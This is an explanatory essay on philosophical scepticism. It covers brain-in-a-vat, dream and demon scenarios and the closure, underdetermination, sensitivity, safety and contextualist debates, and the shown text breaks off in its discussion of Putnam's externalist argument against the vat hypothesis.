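# Brains in Vats and Undetectable Deception: Can Evidence Certify Beliefs When Its Source May Be Corrupted?

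## What are brain-in-a-vat scenarios, and what do they have in common?

The brain in a vat is a thought experiment in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and reasonable belief. A living brain floats in a tank of nutrients, with wires connecting its nerve endings to a computer. The computer sends the brain the same electrical impulses that a body would, so it has the experiences of an ordinary life, such as eating breakfast and walking to work. It falsely believes that it has legs. Philosophers use the case mainly to ask how anyone could know that they are not in the same situation.

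The brain-in-a-vat scenario is a modern example of an older kind of scenario, the sceptical hypothesis. A sceptical hypothesis describes a situation in which a person has the same evidence they actually have, but their beliefs about some subject are false, or at least are not knowledge.

*Evidence* is what a person has to go on in forming a belief. Philosophers disagree about whether it includes only how things seem or also facts about the world, such as the fact that there is a tree where someone sees one. *Justification* is the support that makes a belief reasonable to hold, and *knowledge*, on most accounts, requires at least a true belief with enough of that support. Philosophers also disagree about how much is enough. The seventeenth-century French philosopher René Descartes wanted a reason so strong that no stronger reason could shake it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes'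 Epistemology* notes that many readers find this standard too demanding, because almost nothing we ordinarily call knowledge would meet it. To *certify* a belief is to give it support that holds without first assuming that the source of the evidence is sound. A thermometer reading of 25 degrees supports the belief that the room is warm but does not certify it, because that support depends on assuming that the thermometer works.

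### Dreams, demons and a very short past

Descartes set out the classic sceptical hypotheses in the first part of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He wanted a foundation for the sciences that nothing could undermine, so he resolved to withhold belief from anything he could find a reason to doubt, whether or not he could show it was false. His senses had sometimes misled him about small or distant things, but that seemed a poor reason to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown with a piece of paper in his hands. Dreams gave him a better reason, because he had dreamt exactly that while lying undressed in bed.

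The possibility that he is dreaming does not give Descartes reason to doubt everything. He compares dream images to paintings. A painter who invents a monster still assembles it from the limbs of real animals, and even a wholly new invention needs real colours. He suggests that dream images must likewise have some real ingredients, and that the simplest of these include shape, quantity and number. Two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. He needs a stronger supposition to doubt arithmetic, so he supposes that an all-powerful God has arranged for there to be no earth and no sky while he seems to perceive both, and has made him go wrong every time he adds two and three. He considers the objection that a good God would not do this, and replies that a good God evidently lets him err sometimes, which ought to be just as puzzling. If someone would rather deny that such a God exists,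 Descartes replies that his origin must then lie in fate, chance or a long chain of causes, and that the less powerful the cause, the more likely it is to have produced a creature that is always mistaken.

Descartes introduces his famous demon only after the argument about a deceiving God, and its role is more modest than its reputation suggests. He notices that his old opinions keep coming back, and he admits that they are highly probable and more reasonable to believe than to deny. To counter this habit, he decides to pretend that a powerful and malicious demon has faked the sky, the earth, colours, sounds and his own hands. He does not list arithmetic, which the deceiving God argument had already called into doubt. Later writers often conflate the two figures.

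The British philosopher Bertrand Russell described a scenario about memory instead. He imagined that the whole world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and half-read newspapers, and with a population whose memories are all of events that never took place. Russell argued that because remembering happens in the present, and events at different times have no logical connection that rules the scenario out, a person's memories could be exactly what they are even if there had been no past. He thought the hypothesis tenable but rather dull, and used it only to help analyse what happens when people remember.

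### Two kinds of vat

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, made the vat famous in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. He begins with a single victim, whose brain an evil scientist has removed and connected to a computer. *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the stranger case he goes on to argue about: the universe contains only brains in vats and the computers that feed them, and every thinker who has ever existed is one of the brains. Another entry in the encyclopedia adds that this arrangement came about by chance, with no scientist behind it.

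How much a brain in a vat gets wrong depends on when it was put there. Someone whose brain went into a vat last night is wrong about where she is and about whether she has hands. She is right that there are trees, that Paris is in France and that she went to school, because she learned these things through working eyes and ears before the operation. *Epistemic Angst Intellectual Courage and Radical Scepticism* argues that a case like hers gives a reason to doubt one's current perception, but no reason to think that perception as such can never put anyone in touch with the world. Putnam's brains have never been in touch with a tree, so their error, if it is error, is far wider. Putnam argued that brains with such a history could not even mean what other people mean by "brain" and "vat", but this argument does not apply to someone whose brain was put in a vat last night.

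### What the scenarios share

These scenarios share three features. The person's evidence is the same as in ordinary life, at least if evidence is how things seem. Many of the person's beliefs are false. And a cause, such as a dream, a god, a computer or the world's recent creation, explains why the evidence is the same. Without such a cause, we would be left with the claim that anyone might be mistaken, which few people dispute or find disturbing.

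The last common feature is that the scenario predicts the result of every further test. Descartes tests whether he is awake by moving his head, deliberately stretching out a hand, and feeling it. He observes that what happens in sleep is not so distinct, so if distinctness is a mark of being awake, he is awake. But then he recalls that similar thoughts have deceived him in earlier dreams. A dreamer could run the same test and get the same result, so he concludes that there are "no certain marks" by which to tell the two states apart.

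This reply relies on Descartes's memory of having dreamt and woken up, and someone might object that their own dreams were never that clear. The vat scenario avoids this objection by stipulating that the victim's experiences match ordinary ones. Suppose someone who was put in a vat last night grows suspicious and books a brain scan. The computer works out what a healthy person would see on the hospital's screen and gives her the experience of seeing a brain inside a skull. Every test she can run ends in an experience that the computer supplies. Because the computer copies what she would experience in the ordinary world, the vat hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary view and none of its own. Whether that counts against the hypothesis is a question about probability, which stipulation cannot settle.

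The scenarios differ in what they call into question. In the table, the victim's beliefs have their everyday meaning, though Putnam disputes that they would in his own scenario.

| Scenario | Present surroundings | The past | All of the external world | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes's dream | False | Largely untouched | No; the simplest general features survive | Untouched |
| Deceiving God | False | False wherever it concerns physical things | Yes | Under attack, through errors in calculation |
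| World five minutes old | Mostly true | False beyond five minutes | Only its history | Untouched |
| Envatted last night | False | True up to last night | No | Untouched |
| Putnam's vats | False | False wherever it concerns ordinary things | Nearly; brains, vats and computers exist | Untouched |

Corruption of a person's sources is *global* if it affects every source they have, including memory and any aids to reasoning, and *local* if it affects only some. Only the deceiving God scenario comes close to global corruption. The vat scenario is more limited than its reputation suggests, because philosophers usually describe the computer as supplying the brain's experiences and leaving the brain to do its own reasoning. One could extend the scenario so that the computer tampers with reasoning too.

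### Can every belief be false at once?

A *universal belief falsifier* is a sceptical hypothesis that would make all of a person's beliefs in a whole domain false. The idea seems coherent enough when the domain is the external world. But if a person has a normal stock of beliefs, no deceiver could make all of them false across every domain.

A set of beliefs can all be false together only if there is a possible situation in which someone holds all of them and every one is false. In his Second Meditation, Descartes found a belief that fails this condition, the belief that one exists (the *cogito*, from the Latin for "I think"). It could be false only in a situation without the believer, and then there would be nobody for the demon to deceive. Beliefs in logical truths also fail the condition, because no possible situation makes them false. For example, it is always true that either it is raining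 or it is not. A demon might stop someone from believing this, or confuse them into believing something else, but he could not make it false. The same applies to arithmetic, if its truths could not have been otherwise. A deceiver cannot make two and three add up to six. At most, he can make people who add them get six and feel as sure of it as others do of five. The deceiving God therefore threatens people's confidence in their calculations rather than the truths of arithmetic.

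Contradictory beliefs are a third obstacle for a demon trying to make all of someone's beliefs false. If someone believes in one mood that the bank is honest and in another that it is not, then by ordinary logic exactly one of those beliefs is true, and the demon can't falsify one without making the other true. Similarly, anybody who believes "at least one of my beliefs is false" cannot be wrong about everything, since if all their beliefs were false, that one would be true.

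How much would a believer have to give up to be wrong without exception? Lengyel and St-Pierre (2012), in *Denial Logic*, worked this out formally for justified beliefs. They start from justification logic, in which the formula t:E means that t is a justification for E. To it they add a Denial axiom:

t:E → ¬E

That is, everything the agent has a justification for is false. A second added axiom lets the agent combine justifications for D and for E into a justification for "D and E". The system is consistent, and Lengyel and St-Pierre show how to construct models of it in which the agent has many justified beliefs and all of them are false.

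But this agent has an odd sort of mind. He can have no justification for any tautology, because the Denial axiom, t:P → ¬P, would then make the tautology false. Nor can he have a justification for the axiom itself. If he were justified in believing an instance of it, the axiom would make that instance false, but every instance of an axiom is true, so the system would be contradictory. He also cannot correctly report his own justifications, because if he is justified in believing that t justifies E, then t does not justify E.

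An agent whose justified beliefs are all false can be justified in believing a contradiction, "P and not P", because it is false. But he cannot have one justification for P and another for not-P, because one of the two must be true. A step in the proof that the models work has a worse consequence. If he is justified in believing "if P then Q", that conditional is false, and a conditional of this kind is false only when P is true, so he can have no justification for P. He can therefore never have justification for both premises of the simplest inference, from "if P then Q" and P to Q, which leaves him hardly any reasoning to do.

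Lengyel and St-Pierre apply the logic to a brain in a vat only for its beliefs about its sensory experience. For the rest, they build a larger system with two sorts of justification, one that always leads to falsehood and one that always leads to truth. A brain described this way can prove tautologies. It can also correctly believe that its experience indicates that it has a body, though it has none. This seems the right way to represent the scenario, since the brain is wrong about everything in one domain but its logic still works. They also prove a "Blue Pill" theorem. Roughly, if the brain's false beliefs are coherent, in the sense that any justified belief it can reach could have been true, then there is a model in which they are all true, including "I am not a brain in a vat". The coherence of one's beliefs therefore doesn't indicate which situation one is in. Lengyel and St-Pierre remark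 that the theorem offers little assurance that people are not in vats.

### True beliefs on bad grounds

A person can lack knowledge even when their beliefs are true. In 2010 Jonathan Schaffer proposed a "debasing demon", who leaves a person's beliefs true but corrupts the grounds on which the person holds them. The proposal depends on the difference between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief for those reasons. Bondy and Carter explain this distinction in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*. For example, a juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt might believe the defendant is guilty because he dislikes the defendant's face. The juror does not know that the defendant is guilty, because his belief does not rest on the evidence.

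Schaffer's argument has three premises: knowledge requires a belief properly based on the evidence, any belief can arise on an improper basis, and it can always seem afterwards that the basis was proper. For example, the demon might make a person blindly guess that she has hands and believe it, then leave her with the impression that she had looked. Her belief is true, but on Schaffer's premises she does not know it. The argument also applies to the cogito. A person who believes that she exists cannot be wrong, but it seems she could have merely guessed it.

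Bondy and Carter reply that no such demon is possible. The demon's victim must believe something for a bad reason and later think that her reason was a good one, while still holding the belief on the bad reason alone. On one account of basing, thinking that a reason is good is enough to base a belief on it. The demon's second step would then undo the first, because making the victim think well of the good reason would give her belief a proper basis. But this account has a known difficulty, which Bondy and Carter acknowledge: people sometimes recognise a good reason and still do not base their belief on it. The argument against the demon is weaker if a belief is based on whatever led to it, since a past guess remains a guess whatever the victim thinks later. Bondy and Carter grant that this view suits Schaffer best, though they hold that no plausible account of basing will save him. They also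 concede that he never says the victim must have a particular good reason in mind. A demon who left only a vague sense of having thought the matter through would be harder to rule out.

Other critics, such as Conee in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* (2015), accept that a debasing demon is possible but argue that this strengthens no case for scepticism. Raleigh's *On Being Debased* (2025) offers a new way of resisting the demon argument. Schaffer himself did not conclude that nobody knows anything. Bondy and Carter point out that this conclusion needs two further premises: that people cannot rule the demon out, and that they would have to rule it out in order to know anything.

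## How does being unable to tell the difference become not knowing?

An ordinary person cannot test whether she is a brain in a vat (BIV), but it doesn't immediately follow that she doesn't know she has a body. A sceptic who wants that conclusion needs a principle about what knowledge requires. One candidate is that knowledge requires certainty. Another is closure, the principle that anyone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails a second, also knows the second. A third is the underdetermination principle, that evidence justifies a belief only if it favours that belief over its rivals.

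### Three arguments

Briesen (2010), in *Reconsidering Closure, Underdetermination, and Infallibilism*, sets out the argument from certainty roughly as follows:

1. Evidence justifies you in believing something only if it guarantees that the thing is true.
2. Your evidence that you have a body does not guarantee that you have one, since a BIV could have the same evidence.
3. So you are not justified in believing that you have a body.
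4. Knowledge requires justification, so you do not know that you have a body.

The obvious premise to reject is the first, which demands that evidence guarantee a belief in order to justify it. A vet who has seen a drug cure a thousand dogs has no guarantee that it will cure the next one. If justification required a guarantee, she would have no justification for expecting that dog to recover, and no other prediction from past experience would be justified either. Most epistemologists are *fallibilists*, who hold that evidence can justify a belief without guaranteeing it, so they can reject the premise. Someone who shares Descartes's demanding standard might keep it, but then the argument works only against people who share that standard.

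The closure argument makes no mention of certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in this form, where a BIV is a brain with no body:

1. You know that if you have a body, you are not a BIV.
2. So if you know that you have a body, you know that you are not a BIV.
3. You do not know that you are not a BIV.
4. So you do not know that you have a body.

Closure takes us from the first line to the second. Boult (2013), in *Epistemic Principles and Sceptical Arguments*, illustrates its appeal with a detective who knows that the butler was in the garden at the time of the crime, and that a man in the garden was not in the kitchen, where the crime took place. So she knows that the butler was not at the scene. If closure failed, it is hard to see how she could learn anything by deduction. Much of the dispute is about the third line, which is easy to grant out of modesty about having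 any special knowledge. This report calls it the *ignorance premise*.

The closure argument works only with beliefs that the scenario would make false, so it does not cover the debasing demon, who leaves his victim's beliefs true, or someone who dreams that it is raining while it really is raining. Leite (2009), in *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, notes that the philosopher Barry Stroud used a stronger principle to cover such cases. Under this principle, to know something you must know that every possibility you recognise as incompatible with your *knowing* it is false, including possibilities in which your belief would still be true.

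The underdetermination argument compares two hypotheses. Evidence *favours* one over another when it makes the one more reasonable to believe than the other.

1. If your evidence does not favour having a body over being a BIV, it does not justify you in believing that you have a body.
2. Your evidence does not favour having a body over being a BIV.
3. Only evidence could justify the belief, so you are not justified in holding it.
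4. Knowledge requires justification, so you do not know that you have a body.

Boult borrows an example from Duncan Pritchard to show why the principle behind the first line is attractive. Someone wakes from a drunken sleep in a cinema, in a town that has two, the Odeon and the Multiplex. He only dimly remembers how he got there, and nothing he remembers or sees favours one over the other. He could reasonably believe that he is in one of the two, but it's hard to see what would justify him in believing that he is in the Odeon. The *parity premise* is the claim that your evidence leaves you in the same position about having a body.

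### Do closure and underdetermination come to the same thing?

Anthony Brueckner argued in 1994 that the closure argument depends on underdetermination. On his account, the reason to accept the ignorance premise is that your evidence does not favour your not being a BIV over your being one. But a sceptic can apply the same reasoning directly to your belief that you have a body and reach her conclusion without closure. Brueckner therefore held that the closure argument is superfluous.

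Briesen disagrees because he thinks a sceptic can defend the ignorance premise in another way. Evidence is either empirical or not. You cannot work out where in the world you are by pure reflection, so non-empirical evidence won't show that you are not in a vat. Empirical evidence comes from procedures such as looking or measuring, and it is no stronger than your independent reason for thinking that you really carried out the procedure and did not hallucinate it. To have that reason, you must already be justified in believing that you are not a hallucinating BIV, so empirical evidence cannot be what first justifies that belief. Boult suspects that this argument also relies on underdetermination, since one can still ask why empirical evidence is no help. But the two objections look different, since Briesen's sceptic objects that the evidence presupposes what it should establish, while Brueckner's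 objects that it does not favour either hypothesis over the other.

Closure for justification entails the underdetermination principle. Suppose that closure holds and that your evidence justifies you in believing that you have a body. Then it also justifies you in believing that you are not a BIV, and evidence that supports the first hypothesis and tells against the second surely favours the first over the second. The converse doesn't hold, because evidence can favour a hypothesis over its rival without being strong enough to justify rejecting the rival. Stewart Cohen pressed this point against Brueckner in 1998. Tana, in *Closure, Underdetermination, and the Peculiarity of Skeptical Scenarios*, gives an example in which your evidence makes an ordinary hypothesis 0.5 probable and a sceptical one 0.4 probable. The evidence favours the ordinary hypothesis, but nobody would say that it justifies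 you in believing that hypothesis or in rejecting the sceptical one.

The underdetermination principle is weaker than closure, so it is harder to reject, but the sceptic who uses it needs the parity premise, which is stronger than the ignorance premise. An opponent can refute parity by showing that the evidence even slightly favours having a body, and the ignorance premise would survive that. Tana replies that slight support makes sense for a die, where five chances in six favour its not landing on one, but that a vat scenario puts in doubt whether the evidence gives any support of this kind. The parity premise therefore depends on a question about probability, which is whether experience can shift the odds between the two hypotheses. Until that is settled, it seems safest to treat the two arguments as separate, as Pritchard does in *The Sources of Scepticism*, and not to assume that an answer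 to one will answer the other.

### Mules, hands and barns

Fred Dretske attacked closure in 1970 with an example set in a zoo. You see striped, horse-like animals in a pen marked "Zebra", and you know that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has painted to look like zebras. But you haven't checked whether they are painted mules, and painted mules would look the same. Dretske concluded that you know they are zebras but don't know that they aren't painted mules, even though you can see that the first implies the second.

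He explained this with a theory of *conclusive* reasons. A reason for a belief is conclusive, in his sense, if you would not have had it unless the belief were true. As *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* explains, if there were no zebra in front of you, the pen would be empty or hold some other zoo animal, and you would not have the experience you are having. Your experience is therefore a conclusive reason to believe that you are looking at a zebra, but not that you aren't looking at a painted mule, because a painted mule would give you the same experience. You do have other evidence against painted mules, since zoos have little motive for the trick and somebody would probably talk. But this evidence consists of beliefs about how the world works, and the sceptic about the external world has called all of those into question.

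Robert Nozick developed a similar idea in 1981. Under his *sensitivity* condition, you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. Whether you meet this condition depends on what you would believe in a situation where the belief is false but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one.

The nearest situation in which "I have hands" is false is perhaps one in which you lost your hands in an accident. You would see and feel that they were gone and would not believe that you had them, so the belief is sensitive. "I am not a BIV" is false only if you are a BIV. The computer would then be feeding you experiences of an ordinary life, and you would still believe that you were not in a vat, so this belief is insensitive. On Nozick's account, you therefore know that you have hands but do not know that you are not a BIV. The sceptic is right about the ignorance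 premise, but her conclusion doesn't follow, because closure fails.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* lists an argument from sensitivity among the main arguments against closure: if the correct analysis of knowledge includes a tracking condition like Nozick's, closure fails. Leite (2004), in *Skepticism, Sensitivity, and Closure*, maintains that sensitivity and closure are compatible, though he thinks the sensitivity condition is mistaken anyway. Briesen explains how a sceptic could accept both. Closure fails if a sensitive belief counts as knowledge whenever it meets a few undisputed conditions, but a sceptic can treat sensitivity as necessary for knowledge without treating it as sufficient. On this view, you do not know that you are not a brain in a vat, because that belief is insensitive. By closure, you therefore do not know that you have hands,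 even though your belief that you have them is sensitive.

Saul Kripke produced the best-known objection to Nozick. Suppose you are driving through a district full of fake barns, which are painted fronts, and you stop before one of the few real ones, which is red. Suppose also that the fakes can't be painted red. Your belief that there is a red barn in front of you is sensitive, because if there were no red barn there, you might be looking at a fake, but it wouldn't be red. Your belief that there is a *barn* in front of you is insensitive, because if there were no barn there, you might well be looking at a green fake and taking it for a barn. So on Nozick's condition you could know that there is a red barn there and not know that there is a barn there. This failure of closure is absurd, even if giving up closure for painted mules and vats may be tolerable.

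Nozick's defenders can reply that your reason for believing there is a barn is the look of a *red* barn, and you would not have had that experience if no barn had been there. Dretske states the condition this way, and it handles the case. But they have to be careful about how much of the experience they hold fixed. Leite (2009) observes that if the test compares your situation with one in which your experience is exactly the same but your belief is false, many ordinary beliefs fail, including "I have hands."

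Even a case without fakes can challenge the idea that knowledge requires sensitivity. In an example Leite adapts from Timothy Williamson, you look at a twenty-foot pole and see that it is more than ten feet tall. The pole has two sections that could easily separate, and the lower one is nine and a half feet long. You are poor at judging heights, so if only the lower section were standing, you would still think it was over ten feet. Your belief is therefore insensitive, but surely you know, looking at a pole twice that height, that it is more than ten feet tall. If sensitivity isn't necessary for knowledge, then the fact that you would still believe you were not a BIV if you were one does not show that you don't know you aren't one.

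Brueckner also doubted that sensitivity explains our ignorance about vats, but for a different reason. He imagined a vat whose nutrients make the brain suspend judgement on whatever its experience inclines it to believe. If you were in that vat, you would not believe that you were outside it, so your actual belief that you are outside it passes Nozick's test. Brueckner thought you still would not know this. Boult finds the example unconvincing, since you can notice that you are not suspending judgement, but he thinks Brueckner's general approach was right. In an ordinary vat, you would go on believing that you were not in one because you would have the same evidence as now. Failing Nozick's condition therefore seems to be more a consequence of the difficulty than its source.

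### Could we know that we are not in a vat?

Ernest Sosa argued in 1999 that Nozick had the condition backwards, and that knowledge requires *safety* rather than sensitivity. A belief is safe if you would not easily have held it without its being true. We test for safety by considering nearby situations in which you hold the belief and checking whether it is true, whereas we test for sensitivity by considering situations in which the belief is false and checking whether you would still hold it.

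A belief can be safe without being sensitive. In one of Sosa's examples, you drop a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building, and it seems you know that it will soon be in the basement. If it weren't going to arrive, perhaps because it had snagged, you would still believe that it would, so your belief is insensitive. But it is safe, because bags in this chute hardly ever snag. The belief that you are not a BIV is also insensitive but safe. If the world is roughly as people think, there are no vats of the relevant kind nearby, and you could not easily have been in one. In every nearby situation in which you believe that you are not a BIV, you are right. Sosa could therefore keep closure and reject the ignorance premise, which he suggested tempts people because they confuse safety with sensitivity.

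All this depends on the world being roughly as people think. A BIV who reasoned through Sosa's argument would find it just as persuasive, and her belief would be false. The usual reply is that you can know something without being able to prove that you know it. On a safety account that is correct, because a belief can meet the safety condition whether or not you can show that it does. But all your support for the belief still depends on your sources being sound, so the belief's safety does not certify it.

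Safety is also very easy to achieve. Someone who believes on a whim that he is not a BIV has a belief exactly as safe as a philosopher's, so if safety were enough for knowledge, the whim would be knowledge. Sosa can add further conditions, such as a requirement that the belief come from an ability to get such things right, but then he must say what ability detects the absence of vats. Kripke's barns raise another difficulty. In that district you could easily have mistaken a green fake for a barn, so your belief that there is a barn is unsafe, although your belief that there is a red barn is safe. To save closure, Sosa has to count only nearby cases in which you hold the belief on the same basis.

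Other critics deny that knowledge needs safety. In a case Juan Comesaña described in 2005, a woman at a crossroads tells guests that a party is at the house down the left-hand road. You believe her, and she is right. Unknown to you, the host wants to avoid a man called Michael. If Michael turns up, the woman will give him the same directions and then telephone the host so that the party can move. You nearly came disguised as Michael, and if you had, she would have told you the same thing and your belief would have been false. Comesaña thinks you still know where the party is.

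### A standard that moves

Denying closure leads to odd remarks such as "I know that I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat." Keith DeRose called these "abominable conjunctions" in 1995, and he offered a way to avoid them while explaining why the sceptic is so persuasive. On his view, *contextualism*, the word "knows" requires a person to be in a stronger epistemic position in some conversations than in others. Similarly, a speaker can truly call a boy "tall" at a school and deny it at a basketball trial, though his height hasn't changed.

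DeRose measured the strength of a person's position by how far her beliefs keep matching the facts in situations less and less like the actual one. In ordinary talk, they only need to match in fairly similar situations. But when someone asserts or denies that a person knows a particular thing, the standard tends to rise until only a sensitive belief counts as knowledge. When a sceptic denies that you know you are not a BIV, the range of relevant situations expands to include those in which you are one. In those situations you would be wrong to believe that you are not a BIV and that you have hands, so by that standard you know neither, though you know both by the ordinary standard. Closure therefore holds in any conversation where the standard stays the same throughout.

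David Lewis reached a similar position in 1996 by a different argument. He thought fallibilism sounded mad, because it permits someone to say "I know, but I could be wrong." So he gave a definition of knowledge that looks infallibilist, on which you know something if your evidence eliminates *every* possibility in which it is false, except those we are properly ignoring. Your experience never eliminates the possibility that you are a brain in a vat, but most of the time we properly ignore it, and you know a great deal. When someone brings it up, however, we attend to it and so are no longer ignoring it. Lewis concluded that we lose knowledge for as long as we are doing epistemology.

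Many philosophers think this concedes too much. It makes the sceptic right whenever she is speaking, and she never claimed more than that. In ordinary conversation, you do count as knowing that you are not a BIV, but only because nobody has mentioned vats, which is a strange thing for knowledge to depend on.

Stephen Schiffer objected in 1996 that contextualism also misdescribes speakers. If "know" shifted its standard in this way, people who accept the sceptical argument would have to be confused about what they are saying, since they think the sceptic's conclusion contradicts their everyday claims to know things. Nobody makes that mistake about "here" or "I". People who come to doubt that they know something usually withdraw what they said before, rather than explain that they had been using a laxer standard. Contextualists can point to words like "flat", since people do hesitate to call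 a surface flat when someone mentions microscopic bumps. But even if contextualists are right about what "know" means, their theory does not settle whether a person's evidence is any better than a BIV's.

### Does the scenario need an answer?

Baumann (2019), in *Brains in Vats?*, suspects that people find the brain-in-a-vat story impressive because of irrelevant details. The surgery doesn't matter, because a brain could always have been in a vat. The missing body doesn't matter either, because the sceptical problem stays much the same if the brain has hands, or even a whole body. Nor do the wires, because an unusual way of forming beliefs isn't necessarily a bad one. A kindly scientist who wanted the brain to have true beliefs could feed it accurate information about the tree next to the house, and it would be strange to deny that the brain had knowledge just because of the wiring. Without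 these details, the story shows only that one's beliefs might be false, or that one's way of forming them might be unreliable. Baumann thinks neither possibility makes a good sceptical argument without a contentious theory of knowledge.

Returning to the brain in the vat, he grants that you cannot know that you are not a BIV, but holds that you can know you are not a *handless* BIV. You can know that a conjunction is false by knowing that one part is false, and here you know that you are not handless. Similarly, nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) is true, but you know that the conjunction "two and two do not make four, and Goldbach's conjecture is false" is false, because you know that two and two make four.

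This is ingenious, but a sceptic can avoid it by choosing a different belief, such as the belief that you are *seeing* your hands. If you are in a vat and the computer is making up that experience, you are not seeing your hands, even if you have them. By closure, knowing that you see your hands would therefore require knowing that you are not in such a vat, which Baumann concedes you cannot know. His stripped-down version also leaves out the original scenario's combination of error with evidence that is just as it would be without the error. Neither fallibility nor unreliability alone includes that combination, and the parity premise depends on it. Baumann replies in advance that anyone who thinks irrelevant features become relevant together needs to argue for it, but the underdetermination argument seems to be such an argument.

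In a 2009 paper, Leite responds to the sceptic by starting from everything we normally believe, including that there are no evil demons and, so far, no brains in vats. From there, we could simply say that the sceptic's ignorance premise is false. Leite compares the sceptic's argument to this one: if this is the twenty-first century, the year is after 1999; the year is not after 1999; therefore, this is not the twenty-first century. The argument is valid, and the right response is to reject the second premise.

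Leite rejects the natural objection that your evidence would be the same if a demon were deceiving you. He asks us to imagine a man who, when drunk, slurs his words but is always convinced that he is speaking clearly. While drunk, he seems to himself to have the same evidence he has when sober. It doesn't follow that, when sober, he lacks good evidence that he isn't slurring. Likewise, Leite argues, your evidence now includes the fact that there are no demons, and a demon's victim would only seem to have that evidence.

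Leite argues that closure doesn't forbid you to use such facts either. Closure implies that to know about the world you must also know that no demon is deceiving you, but the sceptic needs you to know this *beforehand*. A professor may be unable to know that she is on the graduate faculty without knowing that she may sit on doctoral committees, and vice versa, but she doesn't have to know either one first. It would be disastrous to require, as a general rule, that before you can know something you must know that everything incompatible with it is false. Under that rule, you could know that there is no demon only if you already knew it.

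A sceptic might make a narrower demand, that if a hypothesis would make you unreliable about a whole subject, you need grounds from outside that subject for rejecting it. Leite tests this with a silly hypothesis, that the children of brunet parents are dreadful at weighing evidence and have badly distorted senses, which their brains cover up. To reject it, someone with a brunet parent has to use the faculties it calls into question. She is still entitled to dismiss it, because there is no reason to believe it.

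Much depends on that last clause, and Frances (2005), in *Skepticism Comes Alive*, helps to show why. He describes a student, Jo, who believes correctly that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. At university she learns that respected experts favour a solar flare or a run of supervolcanoes, and she cannot rule these out. It seems she no longer knows, because the rival hypotheses are *live*, meaning that people in a position to judge have reasons for them. No one has any such reason to think that they are in a vat. Leite agrees that a good reason in favour of a hypothesis would restrict what you could use against it. So his reply is strongest against a possibility that somebody has merely described, and evidence of actual deception would weaken it.

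Leite makes a good case that ordinary standards do not lead to scepticism by themselves, but he leaves open what this implies about whether scepticism is *true*. His reply also uses sensory beliefs to defend sensory beliefs, as does G. E. Moore's famous proof of an external world from the existence of his two hands. This may be perfectly reasonable, but it does not certify the beliefs being defended.

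### What it costs to answer the underdetermination argument

The underdetermination argument is the hardest of the three to answer. Fallibilism doesn't answer it, because the argument doesn't assume that knowledge requires a guarantee, only that it requires evidence favoring one hypothesis over the other. Rejecting closure doesn't answer it either, as Tana argues against Cohen. Even if you know that you have hands and needn't know that you are not a BIV, you still have to explain why your evidence makes it more reasonable to believe that you have hands. Safety doesn't explain this, since it concerns how easily you might have been wrong, not what your evidence supports.

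Someone can reject the principle and hold that evidence can justify a belief without favouring it over a known rival. But then the man in the cinema could be justified in believing that he is in the Odeon, and it is hard to say why his neighbour would be wrong to believe, on the same evidence, that they are in the Multiplex.

Rejecting the parity premise looks more promising, and Leite does this by counting facts about the world as evidence. The drawback is that people can be badly wrong about what evidence they have, and cannot find this out by reflection alone. A brain in a vat that has had all your experiences would reason the same way you do, and just as carefully, yet you would have good evidence and it would not. Leite accepts this, and says that you are both equally blameless. Anyone who thinks that evidence is only how things seem must instead show that the way things seem favours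 an ordinary world over a vat.

A third response is that justification doesn't always come from evidence, and that people are entitled to trust their senses by default. Its defenders have to explain why the same entitlement doesn't extend to astrologers. Finally, one can deny that knowledge requires justification. Then you may well know that you have a body, but you might have no better reason to believe it than to believe that you are a brain in a vat.

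## Does Putnam show that we are not brains in a vat?

Briesen's sceptic assumed that nobody can work out by pure reflection where in the world they are. Putnam thought reflection could at least rule out that we have always been brains in vats. His argument, in *Brains in a vat*, the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), rests on what it takes for a word to refer to something. If he was right, the sceptic's ignorance premise is false for that scenario, and we can escape her conclusion without giving up closure.

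It matters that Putnam's BIVs have been in vats all their lives, because his argument depends on what their words have been causally connected to.

### What a word needs in order to refer

Putnam begins with an ant crawling over sand. By chance it leaves a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict him. Putnam concludes that likeness alone does not make a mark a picture of something, and he thinks the same is true of words and mental images.

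Putnam had already made a similar point in the 1970s with a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Suppose you have a double there. When your double says "water", most people judge that he is talking about XYZ, although everything seems the same to him as it does to you. The natural explanation is that he has spent his life drinking and washing in XYZ and has never come across H2O. This judgement reflects *semantic externalism*, the general view that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on what the speaker has been in causal contact with.

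The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states the *causal constraint* that Putnam drew from such cases: a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. This is weaker than a causal theory of reference. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, points out that Putnam needs causal contact only as a necessary condition, and only for suitable words such as "elephant". Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, allow the contact to be indirect, since people can pick up a word from others who have had the contact, or define it in terms of things they have met. They admit that a simple causal condition can't cover every word, because many things we talk about, such as numbers, don't cause anything. But the condition is plausible for words such as "tree", "brain" and "vat".

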